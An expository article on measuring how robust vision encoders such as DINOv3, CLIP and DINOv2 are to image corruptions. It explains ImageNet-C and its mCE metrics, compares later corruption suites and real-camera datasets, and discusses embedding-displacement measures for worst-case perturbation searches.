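# Finding failure modes of vision encoders with learned and adversarial perturbations

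## Vision encoders and the ImageNet-C test

A vision encoder is a neural network that maps an image or video clip to a vector, called an embedding, or to a grid of vectors. Other systems use this output in place of the pixels. Engineers train encoders on very large collections of images and reuse them for many tasks, so researchers want to know how well they work when an image is noisy, blurred or badly lit. The usual test, ImageNet-C, applies a fixed list of hand-designed image degradations, called corruptions, and counts the errors. Researchers can instead search for the image changes that make one particular encoder fail. They can follow the encoder's gradients, vary the settings of a simulated camera, or train a second network to produce the harmful changes.

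### From pixels to embeddings

One example of a vision encoder is DINOv3, trained at Meta (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). Its largest version cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels yields 1,024 patches. It outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for each patch and one more vector of the same length, the CLS token, for the image as a whole. Tasks that depend on location, such as estimating depth, use the patch vectors, while classification usually uses the CLS token.

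DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was trained on 142 million images without captions or labels, while OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). Neither kind of training gives the encoder a list of categories to choose from, so a tester has to add a way to turn its output into category predictions before counting errors.

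The commonest addition is a linear probe. The tester runs the encoder over labelled images, leaves its weights untouched, and fits a single linear layer that turns each embedding into one score per category. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, the layer computes

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,1000\}}\left(w_k\cdot e(x)+b_k\right)$$

where *e(x)* is the embedding of image *x*, and the weights *w* and offsets *b* are all that the probe learns. A linear layer can do very little by itself, so its accuracy mostly reflects how well the encoder has already separated the categories.

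Zero-shot classification needs no labelled training images, but it requires a text encoder that maps text into the same space as the image embeddings. The tester embeds a short phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a frog", and assigns the image to the category whose phrase vector is closest in direction to the image's embedding. CLIP includes a text encoder. DINOv3's image encoder learned from images alone, so Siméoni and colleagues later trained a text encoder to match it.

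Many systems can share one encoder. Siméoni and colleagues built object detection, segmentation and depth estimation on one DINOv3 network with fixed weights. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes PaliGemma, a vision-language model that pairs a frozen SigLIP encoder with a language model. The usual way to harden a network against attacks is to train it on attacked images, but for PaliGemma that would mean retraining the entire model.

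Shared encoders share their weaknesses, for a simple reason. Write a complete system as *h(e(x))*, where *h* is whatever reads the embedding. Suppose a small change turns a picture *x* of a dog into *x′*, and the encoder gives *x′* the same embedding as some picture *z* of a cat. Then

$$e(x')=e(z)\;\Rightarrow\; h(e(x'))=h(e(z))\quad\text{for every }h$$

and no amount of skill in *h* can recover the dog. Exact collisions like this are an extreme case. More often the embedding moves part of the way, and the damage depends on the task: a shift that ruins classification may lie in directions that a depth estimator ignores. Some systems also adjust the encoder during their own training. Depth Anything V2, which estimates depth from one photograph, and VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, both started from DINOv2 and both changed its weights, so they may carry its weaknesses in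 altered form. A flaw in a popular encoder is therefore a risk for everything built on it, though how much each system suffers has to be measured system by system.

### How ImageNet-C is made

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C as a common test for image classifiers. They wanted to prevent changing evaluation criteria and cherry-picked results, which are hard to avoid when every research group chooses its own blur and noise. They wrote fifteen algorithms, each imitating one kind of degradation at five levels of severity, and applied all 75 conditions to the ImageNet validation images. They also wrote four extra corruptions, one for each category of corruption, for researchers to use while developing a method.

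| Group | Corruptions in the test | Spare corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate a physical or technical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation, so that each image gets its own fog pattern, for example. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images have slight compression damage. The procedure doesn't depend on the model being tested, and every model receives the same images,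 so a score from 2019 can be compared with a later one.

The suite can measure robustness to corruptions in general only if the model has not trained on the corruptions in it. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting the test types directly would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. Earlier work had found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur performed poorly on other blurs. In their own experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on images with uniform noise, using a method meant to stabilise its predictions. The network scored worse on ImageNet-C as a whole and did not improve even on the unseen kinds of noise.

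In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote that researchers should not train networks on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Both versions allow any other training data.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

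Let *E* with subscripts *s* and *c* be the share of images that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

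The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the fifteen corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower scores are better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error corrects for difficulty, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. It also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error under brightness raises a model's mCE about 1.6 times as much as one extra point under impulse noise.

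A model can lower its mCE just by becoming better at clean images. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version, which counts only the rise in error above the clean level:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Relative mCE is again the average over the fifteen corruptions. One of the two scores can improve while the other worsens, as JPEG compression shows. The errors below are derived from the published results for AlexNet and two sizes of ResNet.

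| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images (%) | 43.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Average error under JPEG compression (%) | 60.7 | 51.6 | 46.7 |
| Rise above the clean level (points) | 17.2 | 21.4 | 22.8 |
| Corruption error | 100 | 85 | 77 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 124 | 133 |

The published relative values are 126 and 132, with the small differences due to rounding. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 cuts the corruption error from 85 to 77 because the error rate on compressed images falls from 51.6% to 46.7%. The relative error rises because ResNet-50 starts from a better clean score and loses more accuracy under compression, 22.8 points against 21.4. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for classifying compressed photographs, even though compression affects it more.

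The same thing happens over all fifteen corruptions. Between these two networks, mCE falls from 84.7 to 76.7, but relative mCE rises slightly, from 103.9 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The two scores can also improve together. ResNeXt-101, a larger network of a related design, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

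Relative mCE is informative only alongside the clean error. A network that misclassifies every clean image cannot do worse on corrupted ones, so it would get a perfect score of zero. An accurate network's error has much more room to rise.

### Where current encoders stand

Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear probes to DINOv3 and its main competitors, including Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, and reported mCE for each. The DINO models also come from Meta.

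| Encoder | Learned from | Error on clean images (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (7B) | Images alone | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder (G) | Images with text | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 (g) | Images alone | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | Images with text | 10.9 | 30.0 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 is far below ResNet-50's 76.7. If DINOv3's errors are roughly even across the fifteen corruption types, its mCE corresponds to an average error of around 15% on corrupted images, only about four points above its error on clean ones.

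Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are almost tied on clean images, but their mCEs are more than seven points apart. DINOv2 is weaker than SigLIP 2 on clean images but beats it on corrupted ones. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich found that models with similar clean error had fairly similar corruption errors. This is not true of these encoders, so ImageNet-C still measures something that clean accuracy does not.

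The 2025 scores may not be directly comparable with those of 2019, because the test has changed even though the formula has not. The 2019 networks were classifiers trained end to end on ImageNet. The 2025 scores measure an encoder together with a probe, and a different probe might give a different score. The input has also grown from the once-standard 224 by 224 pixels to 512 by 512 for DINOv3 and 448 by 448 for encoders with 14-pixel patches. Other work still probes at the older size, as *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) does on clean ImageNet. Enlarging an already corrupted image also enlarges its grain and blur, so the encoder receives a different signal from the one ResNet-50 received.

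Siméoni and colleagues also chose each probe's learning rate and weight decay by its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, which contains the photographs that ImageNet-C corrupts. The images are therefore not strictly new to the probe. The advantage is probably small, since the choice was among thirty combinations, it used only the clean images, and every encoder in the table went through the same procedure.

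*LAION-C*, a paper that proposes a replacement for ImageNet-C, argues that most of the fifteen corruption types are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale datasets, because those datasets already contain blurred and compressed pictures. If so, a saturating score could come from better generalisation or from exposure to the test distortions, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Researchers were originally asked to state whether they trained on the corruptions, but this has become hard to do when nobody has looked at every image in the training set. The ranking still shows which encoder makes fewer errors on these images, but a low mCE is now weaker evidence of robustness to corruptions the encoder has never seen, which the test was meant to measure.

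Several papers from 2026 use altered versions of the test, so their results are not directly comparable with an mCE. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) works mainly at severity 5 and lets the model adapt to the test images as they arrive. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests DINOv3 and another encoder, AIMv2, on five corruptions at three severities from CIFAR-10-C, a similar test with 32-by-32-pixel images. One of the five is speckle noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for development. The 2018 version of their paper also reported that results on images this small do not predict robustness on larger ones.

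*SwordBench* (2026) uses all nineteen corruptions, including the extra ones, but omits severity 5 on the grounds that it often hides the object and makes classification impractical. DINOv3's score suggests that this is too pessimistic for the suite as a whole. If the average error over the five severities is about 15%, and the error at each of the first four is at least the clean error of 11.6%, then the error at severity 5 cannot be much above 30%, so most of the objects must still be recognisable.

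### The mean over a list and the maximum over a space

All these variants take an average over conditions that somebody wrote down in advance. A search does something else with the same encoder. Let *ℓ* be a loss that is 1 when the system's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right (there are also losses that need no labels and measure how far the embedding moves). Let *C* be a preset list of *m* corruptions, and *S* a search space, meaning the set of all perturbations that the search may choose from. Then

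$$R_{\text{suite}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(h(e(c(x))),y\big)\Big]$$

$$R_{\text{search}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p\in S}\ \ell\big(h(e(p(x))),y\big)\Big]$$

For ImageNet-C, *m* is 75, and mCE is a weighted form of the first expression. The second expression uses the most harmful perturbation *p* for each image *x* with correct label *y*, then averages the results over images.

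The maximum can also go outside the expectation, to look for the single perturbation that does the most harm on average across all images. The result can never exceed the per-image version, because the same perturbation must be used on every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the formula in the single-perturbation form when they contrast their average-case test with worst-case adversarial robustness, although many attacks compute a new perturbation for each image.

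Averaging over the fixed list of corruptions can obscure large differences between them. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives error rates that average about 61% over the fifteen types and range from 32% under brightness to 77% under impulse noise. A search for the highest error that had to choose one of the fifteen types for the whole test set would select impulse noise, at 77%. A search over a continuous space can also test strengths and combinations that are not on the list.

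The maximum loss is harder to estimate and interpret than the mean. Nobody can try every perturbation in a large space, so a search gives only the largest loss it finds, which may be well below the true maximum. A weak search can therefore make an encoder look robust. The result also depends on the limits of *S*. Without a perturbation budget, which caps the size of the change, the search could remove the object from the image, and the resulting "failure" would provide no information about the encoder.

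A search for the worst-case perturbation ignores how often perturbations occur, so it may return one that requires a combination of lens and lighting that never occurs in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead defined corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. ImageNet-C only approximates this, because its average gives fog and frosted glass equal weight even if a given camera never encounters them.

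If a search space includes the ImageNet-C corruptions, the true maximum loss over that space is at least as large as the mean loss on ImageNet-C, whatever the encoder. A higher loss from the search therefore doesn't by itself show that ImageNet-C missed something. The comparison becomes informative when the search finds a kind of change that ImageNet-C leaves out and that also causes errors on images not used in the search.

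## What fixed corruption suites leave untested

Without running a search, researchers have already found several kinds of failure that ImageNet-C misses or barely samples. They varied severity more finely, copied the blur of real lenses, designed corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and rephotographed test images under different camera settings. Each change altered which models looked robust.

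### Severities between the presets

Each severity in ImageNet-C is a fixed setting of an algorithm, such as the width of a blur, and one setting can do very different amounts of damage. Brightening a picture that is already bright hides the objects in it, while brightening a dark one can reveal them. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measured severity by the damage to the image. They used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an automatic quality measure that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined

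$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

An intact image has a value of 0, and an image with no visual information left has a value of 1.

They divided this range into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 test images. ImageNet-C has 250,000 images per corruption, but they cluster around the five presets. Shen and colleagues made 50,000 images per corruption, with settings drawn at random from each algorithm's whole range.

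| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C (%) | Range covered by random settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images with a damage value below 0.5, so its score for that corruption reflects heavy noise and gives little information about light grain. Leaving out the most damaged images matters less, because they have hardly anything left to recognise.

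To score a model, Shen and colleagues estimated its accuracy *a(v)* at each level of damage, fitted a smooth curve that can only fall, and took the area under it:

$$\hat R_a=\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv$$

Two models that were almost tied on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise were further apart on this score, and two versions of a ResNet-50 trained with stylised pictures ranked in the opposite order. The new score depends on a choice too, because it gives every level of damage equal weight, regardless of which levels a given camera produces. The formula allows other weights, for example more weight on heavy snow for a vehicle in the Arctic. VIF can't handle geometric changes such as rotation.

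Shen and colleagues then gave the test to people. Participants recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. The 7,718 people who passed the checks gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range of damage, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, three networks came closest, including the largest DINOv2, which then led the ImageNet-C leaderboard. These three beat people only when the damage value exceeded 0.85. People would probably have done better with more time to look.

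Human accuracy declined in statistically indistinguishable ways under Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise, but at high damage the networks performed better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. Testing a network on one type of noise therefore cannot replace testing it on the others, even where people respond to them in the same way.

### Disk blur and real lenses

ImageNet-C has a similar problem with blur. Its defocus corruption spreads every point into an even disk that is the same for all colours. A real lens spreads a point of light into a less regular shape, called the point spread function, which depends on the lens, the colour of the light and the distance from the centre of the picture. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) built OpticsBench to test whether that shape affects classification.

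They started from the light wave as it leaves the lens. Its deviation *W* from an ideal wave is a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials *Z*, and each coefficient *A* sets the amount of one kind of lens error. In simplified form, for light of wavelength *λ*,

$$W_\lambda=\lambda\sum_n A_n Z_n,\qquad h_\lambda=\left|\mathcal F\!\left\{P\,e^{-2\pi i W_\lambda/\lambda}\right\}\right|^2,\qquad x'_\lambda=h_\lambda * x_\lambda$$

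where *P* is the circular opening of the lens, 𝓕 is the Fourier transform, *h* is the point spread function, and the star means that every point of the image *x* spreads out into the shape *h*.

Disk blur weakens fine detail equally in all directions. Astigmatism and coma, two common lens errors, blur some directions more than others, so a fence might keep its rails but lose its posts. The shape of the blur also differs between the red, green and blue channels, which puts coloured fringes on white petals. A network that depends on colour, or on edges in one direction, could therefore do well under disk blur and badly under coma. To isolate the effect of blur shape, Müller and colleagues adjusted each optical blur until it matched ImageNet-C's disk blur at the same severity on several measures of sharpness and image similarity.

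Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) ran more than 70 classifiers on OpticsBench in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*. They ranked the 50 best under disk blur at severity 4 and compared that order with the order under each optical blur. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.21, so about 60% of pairs kept their order, where chance would give 50%. Without the models trained specifically for robustness, tau was 0.36 for defocus combined with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for a three-lobed error called trefoil, and 0.06 for coma.

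Part of this reshuffling may come from looking only at the top 50, whose scores are close. But scores on each optical blur also predicted scores on the others only weakly to moderately, so replacing the disk with a better single shape would not solve the problem.

OpticsBench applies one type of lens error at a time, whereas real lenses combine them. Müller and colleagues built a second test, LensCorruptions, from 718 published lens designs. They traced light through the designs, sorted them by sharpness and picked 100 at even steps from worst to best. They then blurred images as each lens would at five distances from its centre. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, twelve classifiers averaged 81.0% accuracy with clean images, 67.8% with LensCorruptions and 48.3% with OpticsBench. The ranks below are out of these twelve classifiers.

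| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | OpticsBench (%) | 100 lenses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT large | 81.9 | 56.1 (1st) | 69.4 (6th) |
| ConvNeXt large | 83.1 | 54.8 (3rd) | 73.8 (1st) |
| ViT base | 81.0 | 53.0 (4th) | 67.6 (8th) |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3 | 52.7 (5th) | 72.5 (2nd) |

The two vision transformers (ViTs) do well under OpticsBench's heavy blur but lose their lead under the milder blur of actual lenses. Müller and colleagues noted in 2023 that the blur at their benchmark's higher severities is stronger than a real lens produces across a whole image. A suite with realistic blur shapes can therefore still lead to choosing the wrong model if its blur strengths are unrealistic.

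The simulation leaves out sensor noise, lens flare and the camera's own image processing. The classifiers were mostly trained on labelled ImageNet images, so their rankings may not carry over to encoders such as DINOv3. The lens coefficients are also continuous, so one can search for the most harmful lens instead of sampling a hundred.

### Training images that resemble the test

Training can improve a model's performance on a corruption suite without including any of the suite's corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained small classifiers with various augmentations (random alterations of the training images), none of which was motion blur, and tested them under motion blur. Shifting, shearing and rotating the images still clearly reduced the error, while changing their colours had no effect.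 The method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

To measure this resemblance, they described every image change *t* by the average movement it causes in a trained network's last hidden layer, written here as *g*:

$$f(t)=\mathbb E_{x}\big[g(t(x))-g(x)\big]$$

They then took the distance from the average of a corruption *c* to the nearest augmentation in a large random sample *A*:

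$$d=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

They measured the distance to the nearest augmentation because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, and brightness was one of the exceptions.

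Mintun and colleagues used the same space to build a second suite, ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including plasma noise, ripples like light through water, and sparkles, and kept the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C. They made the two suites equally difficult for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and settled the selection before looking at how any special training method performed. The last two columns below are derived from their results.

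| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

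Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but kept only an eighth of that gain on the new suite. AugMix, which blends several differently altered copies of an image, kept about 60% of its gain. ANT, which trains on noise from an adversarially learned distribution, kept about 40%. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix still ranked first, but it cut the error by 31 points on one type of noise and by just over two on a type of sparkle.

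Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on ImageNet-C-bar, and three of them did better on it, so the new suite is not simply harder. Resemblance between the training images and the ImageNet-C corruptions doesn't fully explain the losses either. Stylised pictures look nothing like those corruptions, yet training on them lost two-thirds of its advantage. Few cameras will ever produce plasma noise, so a good score on ImageNet-C-bar is evidence of breadth more than of fitness for any particular use.

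These models are from 2021 or earlier, but the problem has probably grown since. Mintun and colleagues could list every augmentation a method used, but nobody can list the corrupted pictures already in web-scale training sets. They also likened the fifteen corruption types to a very small dataset and recommended a held-out set of dissimilar types. ImageNet-C's four spare corruptions are too similar to the fifteen in the test to serve that purpose.

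### From synthetic scores to real photographs

Every test so far alters finished image files. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to such changes carries over to new, unaltered photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so they removed that effect with a quantity called effective robustness:

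$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. *β* is the accuracy on the new test expected of a model with the same acc₁ and no special robustness training, based on a fit to 78 such models.

For models outside that ordinary group, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. That accounts for about 6% of the variation. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average across corruptions, but models trained with those corruptions gained little on ImageNetV2. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did so inconsistently.

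This result is weaker evidence against ImageNet-C than it may seem. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that aren't degraded, so there was little reason to expect a test of blur and noise to predict performance on them. A fairer test needs photographs that were degraded as the camera took them.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, produced such photographs under controlled conditions. They put a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a dark room, displayed 2,000 images from 200 ImageNet categories, and photographed each one many times. They switched the lamps on or off and varied the sensor's sensitivity to light, the shutter speed and the aperture. They also took five shots with automatic exposure under each lighting condition. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Half of the source images are for development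 and half for testing, and the test half uses 27 manual camera settings.

Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with basic colour and tone changes, then repeated the training with DeepAugment and AugMix added. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. When they instead replaced half of the training images with real photographs from the development half and used only crops, flips and resizing as augmentation, accuracy was 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and 51.8% on ImageNet-C.

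The fall of 1.3 points is small, and other results from the same study complicate it. The table gives accuracy for four ready-made models.

| Model | Original files (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | Average over 27 settings (%) | Best settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
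| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

In this table, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix does far better on real captures than the plain ResNet-50. It was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the effect of the augmentation can't be separated from that of the larger training set. It is safer to conclude that a gain on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee a gain under a real camera than to conclude that these methods do harm.

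DINOv2-g and OpenCLIP-H are tied on the original files but differ by five points under automatic exposure. Photographing a screen barely lowers accuracy when the camera is set well, since DINOv2-g reaches 94.2% at the best settings. Its ten-point loss under automatic exposure therefore comes mainly from the camera's automatic settings. The average over the 27 settings is harder to interpret because some of those photographs are too dark or too bright to show the object.

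A glowing screen is also an unusual subject for a photograph. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, with 192,000 photographs. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, which is closer to photographing ordinary objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* also showed experimentally that camera settings have to suit the model and scene, so one encoder may fail on a photograph that another handles well.

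*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent support for using synthetic corruptions. It tested models that assign a category to every pixel. Their scores under ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions at severity 3 had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on real driving images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A model's score under its single worst corruption predicted its real score slightly better than its average across the corruptions did, which is mildly encouraging for worst-case searches.

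Synthetic corruptions varied in how well they correlated with their real counterparts. The correlation was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, but only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.270 between brightness and night. Synthetic frost predicted real fog better than synthetic fog did, at 0.680, so a high correlation does not show that a corruption resembles the real condition. Agnihotri and colleagues also correlated raw scores, without the correction for clean accuracy that Taori and colleagues applied. A generally better model will score higher on both tests, which may account for much of the 0.759 correlation. That correlation is high enough to be useful for choosing between models, but it is weaker evidence that the corruptions reproduce the failures that bad weather causes.

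### Enlarged suites as the rival

None of these studies needed to search for an encoder's weaknesses. Shen and colleagues drew settings at random, Müller and colleagues took shapes from optics, Mintun and colleagues chose among thirty image filters, and Baek and colleagues stepped through a grid of camera settings. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) went further by offering a method for selecting corruptions so that the suite predicts robustness to natural changes better than existing suites do.

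Anyone can combine these suites. ImageNet-C has 75 conditions, OpticsBench adds 20 and ImageNet-C-bar adds 50. Applying all 145 to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images gives 7.25 million images for each encoder, with no gradients to compute. A gradient search that took 100 steps on each validation image would need 5 million forward passes and as many backward passes, so the combined suite would not clearly take more compute.

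A search therefore has to find failures that both the original fifteen corruptions and this enlarged suite miss. Finding that an encoder fails under coma or light noise is not enough, because a blur test with 20 conditions could reveal the first failure and a finer set of severities could reveal the second.

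## How failure is measured in an encoder without labels

A search needs a number to maximise, and researchers choose between two. Displacement is the distance a perturbation moves the embedding, and measuring it takes nothing but the encoder. Task loss is the error of a complete system, so it also needs a head *h*, such as a linear probe or a depth estimator. For an image *x* with correct answer *y*, the two searches look for

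$$\max_{p\in S}\ d\big(e(p(x)),\,e(x)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{p\in S}\ L\big(h(e(p(x))),\,y\big)$$

where *d* is a distance between embeddings. For classification, *L* is usually the cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the head gives the correct category. It rises smoothly as the answer gets worse, whereas a count of errors gives a gradient search no direction to follow.

### Cosine, Euclidean distance and the smallest enclosing ball

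Hongbin Liu and colleagues define three displacement measures in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They apply one type of perturbation to an image at every setting in a range, including a setting that leaves the image unchanged, and measure how widely the embeddings spread. They scale each embedding to length 1, so that all of them lie on a sphere. If *z* with subscript *k* is the scaled embedding at setting *k*, the measures are

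$$R_{\cos}=\frac{1-\min_{j,k}\cos(z_j,z_k)}{2},\qquad R_{\text{euc}}=\frac{\max_{j,k}\lVert z_j-z_k\rVert}{2},\qquad R_{\text{rad}}=\min_{c}\max_{k}\lVert z_k-c\rVert$$

The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. A value of 0 means the embeddings did not move, and higher values mean less robustness.

The Euclidean measure is the square root of the cosine measure. For two vectors *a* and *b* of length 1,

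$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{2}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{2}}$$

When embeddings are scaled to unit length, the pair with the smallest cosine is also the pair farthest apart, so cosine and distance always give the same ranking. Without scaling, the rankings can differ because cosine ignores length. This matters because some vision-language models use the unscaled embedding, as *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out.

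Liu and colleagues want a measure to have five properties:

- It lies between 0 and 1.
- Widening the range of settings never lowers it.
- It is 0 if every perturbed image has the same embedding as the original.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of some set of perturbed images add up to zero, as they do when they point evenly in all directions.
- Rotating the whole embedding space leaves it unchanged.

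Only DivergenceRadius has all five properties. For example, three embeddings at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero, and DivergenceRadius gives them 1, while the cosine measure gives them 0.75 and the Euclidean measure 0.87.

This advantage hardly matters in a search. Liu and colleagues report that such an even spread never occurred in their tests. A search that compares one perturbed image with its original involves only two embeddings, and the radius of the smallest ball around two points is half the distance between them. DivergenceRadius then equals the Euclidean measure, and the same perturbation is the worst under all three measures.

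None of the five properties concerns what the images show. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would get a perfect score of 0. Liu and colleagues came close to producing such an encoder in one of their fine-tuning experiments, which trained CLIP to keep its embeddings stable under JPEG compression. When they left out the loss term that keeps the new embeddings of clean images close to the old ones, DivergenceRadius fell to 0.01 and zero-shot accuracy fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories.

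### Six encoders under nine perturbations

Liu and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders under nine perturbations based on ImageNet-C. They used five evenly spaced settings of each perturbation, within ranges they considered realistic, such as JPEG quality from 30 to 70. The outputs of CLIP's vision transformers always moved less than those of its ResNets of similar size. Outputs mostly moved more in larger CLIP encoders than in smaller ones, but less in the larger DINOv2 encoder than in the smaller one. At equal size, neither CLIP nor DINOv2 consistently moved less. On ImageNet, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2, but under defocus blur it was 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2.

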